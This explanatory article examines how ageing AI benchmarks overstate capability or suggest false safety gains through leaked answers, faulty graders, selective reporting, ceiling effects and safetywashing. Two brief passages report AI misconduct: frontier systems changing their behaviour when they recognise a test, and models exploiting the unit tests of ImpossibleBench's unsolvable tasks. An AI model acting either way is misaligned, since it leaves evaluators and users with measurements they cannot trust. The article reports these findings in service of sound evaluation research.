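# Outdated AI benchmarks: how their scores can overstate capability and give false assurance of safety

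## What a benchmark is and how it goes out of date

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare models. As in a school exam, every model gets the same questions, and people treat its score as a measure of something broader, such as skill in mathematics or a disposition to refuse harmful requests. Benchmark results have influenced interest in AI and funding for it for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how in 1987 a speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the best AI could not beat plain statistical methods. That result contributed to about 25 years of low interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet revived enthusiasm for AI.

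A benchmark's tasks stay the same while models improve, so benchmarks go out of date, some within months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes new capability benchmarks as regularly "introduced, improved on, gamed, and saturated". Scores often stay in use after the test has stopped being useful. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, warn that without guidance on when to retire a test, its scores risk "over-valuing model capabilities, or worse, obscuring capabilities and safety-washing". Safety-washing means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

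### From question to leaderboard

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together represent a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks how long two pumps take to fill a tank together if one alone takes six hours and the other takes three. The options are (A) nine hours, (B) four and a half hours, (C) two hours and (D) one and a half hours. The harness, which is the software that runs the test, sends the model the question and an instruction to reply with a single letter. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, compares the reply with the answer key and awards a point for C. The benchmark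 score is the share of questions that earned a point, so 870 points on 1,000 questions is a score of 87%. Blind guessing among four options would earn about 25%, so that is the baseline for judging a score, rather than zero.

Exact matching takes little effort, and Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the 445 benchmark articles they reviewed used it for at least part of the scoring. But it can mark correct answers wrong. For example, a model that correctly replies "two hours" loses the point if the grader accepts only the letter of the answer choice.

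Coding tasks need another kind of grader, because nobody can list every acceptable program in advance. Suppose an item gives the model a function that computes the median of a list but fails when the list has an even number of entries, and the model has to repair it. The grader runs unit tests, which are short programs that feed known inputs to the repaired function and check the outputs. For example, the list 1, 3, 5, 7 must give 4, and so must the list 2, 9, 4. The item counts as solved only if every test passes. A wrong repair can pass if there are too few tests, and a correct one can fail if a test demands a particular error message for an empty list when the task never specified a message.

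Leaderboards rank models by score, and developers report their own results in system cards, which they publish with a model to describe its capabilities and safety tests. Readers tend to treat the ranking as meaningful even where the gaps are small. This habit has little statistical backing, because only 16.0% of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

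### What a score is evidence of

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. It matters for AI because benchmarks are named after broad abilities or traits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working applications. Sometimes it is doubtful whether a benchmark measures the property it is named after at all. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, was more similar to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

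Benchmarks also differ in what they measure. A capability test measures what a model can do, and a propensity test measures how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds propensity tests for mild traits such as risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge), and reports that these traits predictably change task performance between systems of similar capability. Safety work also uses dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example in biology or cyber attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such a test as a set of proxy tasks that should show whether a system is approaching a threshold beyond which severe harm becomes possible.

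Capability tests and propensity tests cannot replace each other. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats a system's capability as one part of the hazard and its propensity to use that capability as another, and says current tests are insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. Propensity tests are further complicated by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to the 2026 edition of the consensus, some frontier systems now notice tests and change their behaviour. This can make a new test as unreliable as an old one.

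### Four ways a test outlives its use

The most visible way a benchmark goes out of date is saturation. Every benchmark has a ceiling, the highest score a model can get in practice, and it can be below 100%. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a count that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. If a perfect model lost the point on each of those questions, the ceiling for honest answers would be about 93.5%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark is in stagnation. For example, the top models may all score around 30% because the tasks are too hard for them or the measurement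 is too noisy, and a better training method could spread their scores out again. Scores can also stop rising because researchers lost interest in the benchmark, according to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022).

Saturation is different from matching human performance. Models that have all passed the human score can still differ measurably from one another, and the benchmark then still works. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a saturated benchmark was valid, the task can count as solved. If every current model scores 100% on a test of three-digit addition, for example, that result is accurate, but it cannot show which of two models is better or that neither has improved. San Joaquin and colleagues name MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of programming problems) as benchmarks that have reached or approached their ceilings.

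A benchmark also goes out of date when its answers leak. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It usually happens without cheating, since developers train on text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted. A model trained on the pump question and its answer can reply C without adding the two rates. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and circulate them less. Reusing items makes contamination worse, and 42.6% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues took items from earlier benchmarks. The usual precaution is a held-out test set, a collection of questions that the benchmark's makers keep private so that nobody can train on them.

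A benchmark may have faulty tasks or a faulty grader from the start, but these faults matter more as models improve. A few wrong answer keys are hardly noticeable when a model gets half of the items wrong, but they may account for most of its errors when it gets only 5% wrong. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it analysed.

Finally, the task or an assumption behind it may stop mattering. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, gives making words from a bag of letters the same weight as causal reasoning, and San Joaquin and colleagues doubt that the word task is still of use to people who develop reasoning models. They make a similar complaint about the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find a single fact in a very long document. Real applications mostly have to collect several facts and reason over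 them. A model can earn a perfect and perfectly honest score on such a test while the score bears on almost nothing that its users need. (The paper's own list of grounds for retirement is longer, at seven, but most of the rest are variants of these.)

Contamination pushes scores towards the ceiling sooner, and near the ceiling the ranking depends on faulty questions. A score of 95% may therefore combine skill, recall of answers seen in training, and lucky matches with errors in the answer key, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

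### Three different errors

To distinguish the consequences that San Joaquin and colleagues list, suppose a model scores 92% on an old benchmark.

A model that scores 92% on a benchmark may have seen some of the questions in training, and would score only 84% on new questions of equal difficulty. The score then overstates its capability. Or the remaining 8% of the questions may have wrong answer keys, so that a much stronger successor also scores 92% and its improvement is hidden. Or the benchmark may be labeled "ethics", and the model may have improved on its predecessor's 80% because it reads long questions more accurately, with no change in how it acts. The 92% is then a correct count of correct answers, but the label is wrong, and reporting the rise as progress on safety is safetywashing.

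These errors need different fixes. Fresh questions expose the memorised answers, and harder questions with correct answer keys reveal the hidden gain. Neither would help with the ethics label, because a new and harder ethics exam might track reading skill just as closely. Even a newly released safety test can therefore mislead through safetywashing. Age adds to the problem because, if a test's scores rise with general capability, they will show apparent safety gains for as long as models improve.

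The errors also hurt different people. A buyer who trusts an inflated score gets a worse product than expected. On a dangerous-capability test, a hidden gain is the more serious error, since an inflated score leads a developer to take more care than necessary. When several generations of models all reach the top score on a test, the test cannot show how far the latest has gone beyond that level. This gives some support to the "or worse" in the sentence by San Joaquin and colleagues, at least where the capability is harmful.

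### Where the word "safetywashing" comes from

The word "safetywashing" is modelled on greenwashing, the practice of making a company or product look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a short July 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, to make the behaviour it describes easier to notice. The post opens with an oil company that spends little on maintaining a two-acre butterfly preserve and millions on advertising it. Its AI example is a start-up that planned to train models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

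Scholl may not have been the first to use the word "safetywashing". In the comments under *Safetywashing*, a reader who had worked in AI ethics in 2018 recalled that "safety-washing" was a familiar term in the field, mostly in conversations on Twitter and perhaps Slack. Scholl replied that a search before writing the post had turned up little. In January 2023 another forum post, *Beware safety-washing*, made much the same case, and its author noticed Scholl's post only after finishing a draft. Several people probably came up with the word independently, since it is an obvious one to coin.

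A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* pointed out a weakness in the analogy with greenwashing. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show that a company is doing it wrong.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a research paper with the same title as Scholl's post, defined the term technically as occurring when a technique passes for safety research but improves the safety of AI systems no more than it improves their other properties. This definition does not depend on intent, whereas Scholl's central cases involve deception, although he allows that some of the people who put up a hotel's save-the-towels signs sincerely care. By the paper's definition, an honest researcher who trains a larger model and announces its higher safety score as a safety result has taken part in safetywashing. The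 technical term is less accusatory than the original, but others can check whether it applies by testing whether the safety score moves with general capability across many models, as Ren and colleagues found for many safety benchmarks.

Capability and safety are easy to confuse because they are entangled. A more capable system causes fewer random accidents but could do more damage in the hands of a malicious user. Ren and colleagues observe that this is less of a problem in ordinary computing, where performance and security are easier to tell apart.

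### Who relies on the scores

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as a tool first used for funding decisions that grew into the dominant method of evaluation in machine learning. Private investors presumably also consider a top leaderboard position when deciding what to fund. Desai and colleagues add that benchmarks inform decisions about adoption and research priorities. Their BBQ finding matters for these decisions because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

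Developers also use tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that because developers cannot test constantly during training, they set a safety buffer below the dangerous threshold and choose a result on a set of tests that would show a model has reached the edge of that buffer. This works only if test scores still rise as models improve.

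Governments have begun to write benchmarks into law. San Joaquin and colleagues point to Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act and to a proposed AI law in China. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides for their saturation study, cite Article 51 of the same Act and observe that regulatory processes need stable measurement tools. This is a problem when benchmarks become less able to distinguish between models over time. Companies have little commercial reason to replace an outdated benchmark quickly. A new benchmark breaks the continuity of a leaderboard and can undo earlier claims, and San Joaquin and colleagues see little incentive for an AI developer to retire a test on which its own model looks best.

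## How ageing changes what a score means

Basic statistics can predict the errors in an outdated benchmark's scores. For each way a benchmark ages, a short formula gives the direction of the error. The size of the error depends on a few quantities, such as the share of questions that leaked.

### Leaked answers

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions unaided. Suppose also that 30% of the questions leaked into its training data, and that it recalls the answers to 80% of those. Recall adds points only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong, which is 40% of them. The expected score is 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 69.6%, almost ten points above the model's real ability. In general,

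score = p + f × r × (1 − p),

where p is the share of unseen questions that the model solves, f is the share of questions that leaked, and r is the share of leaked answers that it recalls. The added term is never negative, so the error can only be upward.

Because of the factor 1 − p, a leak helps weak models more than strong ones. A model that truly solves 90% of the questions gains only 2.4 points from the same leak, so its lead over the 60% model shrinks from 30 points to 22.8, but their order does not change. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, base their argument on this distinction between scores and rankings. If all models have memorised a benchmark to a similar degree, every score rises and the ranking stays the same, whereas unequal leakage can reverse it. For example, a model that truly solves 65% and saw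 no answers would rank below the 60% model, whose score the leak raises to 69.6%.

Xiao and Cheng also simulated unequal leakage by giving half of their models an advantage on half of the questions. The ranking did not change meaningfully until the advantage reached about 16 percentage points. But their 47 models differed widely in ability. A much smaller advantage would be enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard, where scores often differ by a point or less.

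The formula assumes that the leaked questions are typical of the benchmark, which they may not be. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, suggests that easy questions may recur online more often because they are shorter and more formulaic. The leak adds only 2.4 points to the score if the model would have solved 90% of the leaked questions anyway, but 16.8 points if it would have solved only 30%.

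How well deleting leaked questions corrects a score depends on the detector used to find them. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) shows that the filtered score is an average of the model's accuracy on the remaining clean questions and on the leaked questions the detector missed, weighted by the number of each. One detector in the paper's tests missed about 14% of leaked questions and wrongly discarded 10% of clean ones. In the example above, this detector would lower the score from 69.6% to 62.0%, which is close to the true score. If 80% of the questions had leaked, however, the filtered score would still be 72.3%.

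### Faulty graders

A grader that rejects correct answers lowers scores. If 10% of the tasks reject every correct answer, a model that solves 95% of the tasks scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and even a perfect model scores only 90%. Graders can also be too lenient, which raises scores. If 10% of the tasks accept any answer, a model that solves 60% scores 64%.

In this example, the faulty tasks account for 18% of the failures when a model truly solves half of the tasks, and 69% of the failures when it truly solves 95%. At 95%, someone who studies the failures to learn what the model cannot do will mostly be studying the benchmark's mistakes.

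A score above the ceiling suggests that the model has memorised answers from the key. If a multiple-choice test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 100 of them, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that scores 94% must have matched the wrong key on at least 40 of those 100 questions, even if it got the other 900 right. A model that errs on 5% of questions, with its errors spread evenly over the three incorrect options, would match the wrong key on only about two of the 100, so 40 matches are far too many to be luck.

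There are other explanations. The model may share a common misconception with the person who wrote the key. On coding tasks it may have found a way to exploit the tests, as models did on the deliberately unsolvable tasks of *ImpossibleBench* (2025). Or the estimated ceiling may be wrong. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when someone on the telephone has finished talking, puts its ceiling at 97.1% and warns that accuracy much above this would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. But that estimate rests on 197 clips judged by one listener, so a score of 98% would be weak evidence of that.

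If a benchmark's faults affect every model equally, they narrow the gaps between scores but don't change the ranking. But some models can reproduce wrong labels more often than others, in which case correcting the labels can reverse a ranking. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found such a reversal between two image classifiers.

### The best of many tries

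Even on a sound benchmark, a model's score varies slightly with the questions the makers happened to choose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats those questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from the score the model would get on the whole pool. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction answered correctly and n is the number of questions. A model that scores 70% on 525 questions has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

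A developer might test ten equally good variants of a model and publish only the highest score. If the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the published score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 3 points too high. The best of two would be about 1 point too high, and the best of a hundred about 5. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value.

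*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment in which two identical copies of a model were submitted to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points on each side, so chance is enough to explain the gap. In practice, developers rarely compare identical variants, and when they pick the highest-rated of several different ones, part of the gain is real because that variant is often better. The size of the total gain is unclear, because the paper's simulations put it at about 100 rating points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

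The 3-point figure is also too high, because variants of the same model tend to fail on the same questions. If the questions happen to suit all ten variants, all their scores rise together, and choosing the best one adds nothing to that shared luck. The expected excess falls from 3.1 points to 2.2 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and to 1.5 if it is 0.75.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, extend the calculation to whole leaderboards and allow for any pattern of correlation between models. They estimate the bias by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of tasks from the benchmark, ranking the models again and measuring how much the winner's score on each draw exceeds its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate is about 0.9 points too high. The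 benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The theory behind the method assumes groups of exactly equal models, which is reasonable when many models are close together at the top of the leaderboard. A model well ahead of all others would win even without luck, so its score needs little correction.

Keeping the questions private does not reduce this error, which comes from the draw of questions rather than from leaks. Adding questions does reduce it, but slowly, because halving the error takes a test four times as long. To bring the 3-point excess below 1 point, the test would have to grow from 525 questions to about 5,000.

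### Small gaps near the ceiling

As scores approach the ceiling, large improvements look small. On 500 questions, a rise from 96% to 98% halves the failures from 20 to 10, which could matter a lot to a user. The two scores have standard errors of 0.88 and 0.63 points, and Miller's formula for comparing separate results combines them into √(0.88² + 0.63²) = 1.08 points. The 2-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that the usual 95% test requires. By the same formula, the difference between a model that misses three of the 500 questions and one that misses none is not statistically significant.

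The Rasch model, which psychologists use to analyse exams and Xiao and Cheng apply to AI models, explains why score gains shrink near the top of a benchmark. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, along an S-shaped curve. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73%. When the chance is already 95%, one more unit raises it only to 98%. Steady progress therefore looks like a slowdown on a fixed test as scores approach 100%.

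If both models answered the same questions, comparing their results question by question can recover some of the lost resolution. Miller recommends this because models tend to agree on which questions are hard. Suppose the weaker model fails 20 questions and the stronger model fails 10. If all 10 are among the 20, the gap is about 3.2 standard errors, which is clear evidence of a difference. If only 5 are, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, still above the threshold. Whether two scores can be distinguished can therefore depend on per-question results, which leaderboards usually leave out.

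Other refinements weaken the comparison. When several questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads it may fail all of them, so these questions carry less information than the same number of questions about separate passages. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the example, the gap of 1.9 standard errors would be about 1.1 or less.

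Compressed scores can still be correct, but it is a mistake to take two nearly equal scores as evidence of nearly equal models, because the ceiling can mask a difference in capability. Akhtar and colleagues base their saturation index on this kind of comparison, using the best observed score in place of the ceiling.

### Goodhart's law

The errors above grow when people start working towards the score. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a pattern in past data usually breaks down when monetary policymakers try to steer the economy by it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

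In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) express this mathematically by writing the measure M as the true goal G plus a discrepancy. They ask how well M still tracks G among the candidates with the highest M. This depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and M has a correlation of 0.9 with G, a model that scores 10 points above average is really about 8 points above it. Selecting models with higher scores still finds better ones, although part of each gain is illusory. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than a bell curve allows, the top scorers may owe their position mainly to the discrepancy. Pushing the measure higher is then either useless for the goal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful to it, which is the strong form.

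Their limiting results do not carry over directly to benchmarks, because the error in a score between 0 and 100% is bounded. But a similar effect can occur on a smaller scale. Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants that truly solve around 70% of the questions, except that ten mediocre ones among them have memorised the answers and score 99%. Keeping the top half by score would do little harm, but keeping the top 1% would leave only the ten that memorised the answers.

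El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the discrepancy is unrelated to the goal. This is doubtful for benchmarks, since under the leak formula weak models get a larger bonus than strong ones. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption and find the same kind of effect when extreme values of both goal and discrepancy are rare, so the main conclusion does not depend on the assumption.

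Developers can overfit a benchmark without training on any of its questions. They try a prompt or a training setting, look at the score, keep what helped and try again, so information about the questions enters the model through their choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, point out that after such a search, the winning score shows which version looked best on those questions. Users, however, need to know how well the result of the whole search will do on new questions. The paper proposes choosing between the finalists on one part of a separate set of questions, scoring the choice on the rest, and repeating this over many splits.

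Repeated selection on a small test may also make the search itself worse at finding real improvements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied automated loops that propose changes to a system and use a fixed set of questions to decide which to keep. After 19 rounds, loops that selected on 16 questions had improved by an average of 6.2 points, measured on 300 questions they had not used. Loops that selected on 256 questions had improved by 14.2. The comparison is rough because there were fewer runs with 256 questions, but it fits the theory that many of the changes kept using only 16 questions scored well by luck.

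*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The winner's curse belongs to the mildest, called regressional, in which the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal. Leaks and deliberate gaming are worse because they raise the score without any gain in ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a static benchmark cannot, by its construction, show how a model will perform once conditions change. That is true of a single score on its own, but if scores on a benchmark have matched success elsewhere across many models, a high score is some evidence of how a model will perform under new conditions, until developers begin to optimise for that benchmark.

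### Which questions stop being informative first

*The Benchmark Ceiling* offers a formal model of how a fixed test wears out. It writes a score as

score = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is the model's real quality, ξ is systematic bias (from leaked answers, for example), ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. As B falls, the noise grows. B is a weighted sum over the questions, and each contributes φ(θ − c) × (1 − z). Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current models and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or become a target for optimisation. The function φ peaks when difficulty equals capability, so a question that every model solves tells us almost nothing, and neither does one that no model can solve. As models improve, the easy questions drop out first and the remaining information concentrates in the hard ones.

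In a small example, a benchmark has three equally weighted questions with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 and no leaks, and φ is a bell curve with a peak of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. B is 1.7 when the best models have a capability of 0, 2.2 when they reach 1, and 0.75 when they reach 3. The fall from 2.2 to 0.75 nearly triples the noise, and at a capability of 3 the hardest question supplies 81% of B. By the paper's equations, then, a hard new benchmark first becomes more informative as models improve, and only later becomes less so. This qualifies the paper's broader claim that fixed benchmarks lose value as models improve.

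The assumption about φ has good support in the theory of exams. In the Rasch model, the information a question gives about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 for a question a model solves half the time and less than 0.05 for one it solves 95% of the time.

The Rasch model leaves out how sharply each question separates strong AI models from weak ones. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) notes that a benchmark's resolution depends on both this sharpness and difficulty. In the standard extension of the Rasch model, a question that is twice as sharp as usual but one unit below the AI models' ability carries about 0.42 units of information, while a question of ordinary sharpness and exactly the right difficulty carries 0.25. A benchmark's makers therefore cannot choose which questions to retire by difficulty alone.

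The questions that seem hardest on a benchmark may be faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the best model solves 95% of the other 950. It fails about 48 sound questions and is marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones, so more than half of the questions that seem hard are faulty. Errors are therefore concentrated among the questions that should still be useful for telling strong models apart.

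The claim that easy questions also leak first is untested. The paper gives a reason for it but no data, and many benchmarks are available online as a single file, so their hard and easy questions would leak together. Researchers could test the claim by estimating each question's difficulty from models that never saw the benchmark, then comparing these estimates with signs of memorisation. Even if the claim is true, a leaked easy question adds little to the score of a model that would have solved it anyway, so scores are inflated most when hard questions leak.

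The paper's own data cover the pay of more than 1,000 professionals on the platform of micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. Those who did the most difficult tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those who did the easiest, which supports the paper's assumption that good hard questions are expensive to write. The data don't show how the difficulty of real benchmarks changes as models improve, which the paper lists as an open research question.

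### Telling the errors apart

| Mechanism | Direction of error | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Score too high | Lower score on new questions of equal difficulty, or a score above the ceiling |
| Graders that reject correct answers | Score too low | Top models fail the same tasks, and experts find their answers correct |
| Graders that accept wrong answers | Score too high | Accepted answers fail a closer check |
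| Publishing the best of many tries | Score too high | Many unreported variants, and a lower score on a fresh set of questions |
| Scores near the ceiling | Differences look too small | Top models lie within about two standard errors of each other |
| Repeated optimisation against a fixed test | Score too high as a guide to the wider skill | Gains on this benchmark but not on other tests of the same skill |
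| Easy questions used up | More noise, with no fixed direction | Every current model solves most of the questions |

Several of these errors usually occur together, and they can partly cancel. Suppose a model scores 65% on a benchmark that may have the leak and the faulty tasks from the earlier examples. If the benchmark has neither, the model can really solve 65% of the tasks. If it has only the faulty tasks, the true figure is 72%, and if it has only the leak, 54%. If it has both, the figure is 60%, assuming the model also gets credit for recalling the stored answer to a faulty task. The score alone doesn't show which of these quite different abilities the model has. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues on similar grounds that results for each question are needed to separate real gains from saturation and contamination.

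Only measurement can show how large these effects are in practice. The formulas apply equally whether 1% or 80% of the questions have leaked, and they cannot show how many variants a developer tried or how many answer keys are wrong. The most direct measurement is to give the same models new questions of the same difficulty.

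## Experiments that re-test models on new questions

Researchers estimate how inflated an old score is by writing new questions that resemble the old ones, running the same models on both sets and measuring how far the score drops. An easier method is to alter the old questions, for example by changing the names and numbers in a word problem. But altered questions stay close to the originals, so a model that has memorised a solution may be able to reuse its steps, in which case the drop will underestimate the inflation.

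The main difficulty is making the new questions as hard as the old ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) divides a drop in score into three parts: the models' adaptation to the old questions, a difference in kind between the two sets, and chance in which questions ended up in each. Using more questions reduces the part due to chance, which seldom exceeds about 2.6 points with 1,000 questions in each set and scores near 90%. But however many questions are used, a single model's scores can't show how much of the remaining drop comes from adaptation and how much from a change in difficulty. If the new questions are 5 points harder, a model that never saw the old ones will still lose 5 points and look contaminated.

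Researchers match the new questions to the original ones on whatever affects difficulty. They also test many models, because harder questions should lower every model's score, while leaked answers raise only the scores of models trained on them.

### The rebuilt ImageNet

By 2019 researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years, and the conventional view was that this must have inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10. They took the new ImageNet photographs from the original source, the image-hosting site Flickr, and from about the same years. Online workers checked the labels using the original instructions. To match the original test's difficulty, the team used selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a photograph shows the object named on its label.

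On the new test images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a well-known early neural network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. These losses were about as large as the gains from five years of progress. The rankings hardly changed, however. The leader on the old ImageNet photographs came third on the new ones, the model in fourth place came first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

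This pattern counts against the conventional view. If tuning had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because they followed the most rounds of tuning. Instead, each percentage point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had already reported smaller drops for newer models. The 2019 paper notes that this test could still miss overfitting that caused about the same drop in every model, because the rankings and the slope would be the same.

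Recht and colleagues also concluded that newer models are more robust. This is less certain, because drops shrink anyway as accuracy approaches 100%. They suggest allowing for this by converting accuracies to positions on a bell curve. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model (98.4% to 95.5%) and a much older method (85.6% to 73.1%) both fell by about 0.45 standard deviations. A new test that was harder by the same amount for every model would give this result.

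The new photographs were probably harder. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, and changing only the rule for choosing among them moved average accuracy by about 14 points. Compared with the old test, accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that matched the original selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on a set with a minimum selection frequency of 70%, and 2.1 points higher on the photographs that workers agreed on most.

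Even the matched set was a poor match for ImageNet. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but each has only a half chance of landing heads on the next flip. Similarly, some unclear Flickr photographs got high agreement by luck from the ten or so workers who saw them, and entered the new test as matches for clearer ImageNet photographs.

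In a simplified model of this process, the share of the new set that follows the intended distribution is n/(n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per photograph and α and β describe how agreement varies across the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and the paper's illustrative value of 2 for both α and β, the share is 71%. The other 29% are in effect unfiltered Flickr photographs. Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers look at each photograph and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. On this estimate, about 70% of the drop came from the matching, and adaptation accounts for at most the remaining 3.6 points.

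### School mathematics with new problems and new numbers

Language models raised a more direct worry than image classifiers because their training data may include GSM8K's problems and solutions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write a new test in the same style, GSM1k, without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote a new one that took the same number. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Models tend to do worse with large numbers, so the team also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. The final test contained 1,205 of the 2,108 drafted problems.

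The team then checked in three ways that GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, and succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people, working for 15 minutes on each test, solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K scored about the same on both tests, although models that old probably solve too few of these problems to reveal a small difference in difficulty.

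Scores fell by as much as 8% on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Memorisation explains part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But even the models with large drops could do the mathematics. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems.

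Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why frontier models' scores dropped only slightly. Their developers may filter training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they saw the old ones. The team leans towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only its largest model.

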